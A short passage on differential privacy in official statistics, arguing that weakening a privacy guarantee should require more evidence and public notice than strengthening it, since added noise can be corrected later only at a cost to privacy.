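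Too much noise is easier to correct than too little, because an agency can later publish more accurate figures, but doing so adds to the privacy loss. This difference is a reason to require more evidence and more public notice before weakening a guarantee than before strengthening one, even though the correction may come too late for a town that has lost funding or for voters in badly drawn districts.
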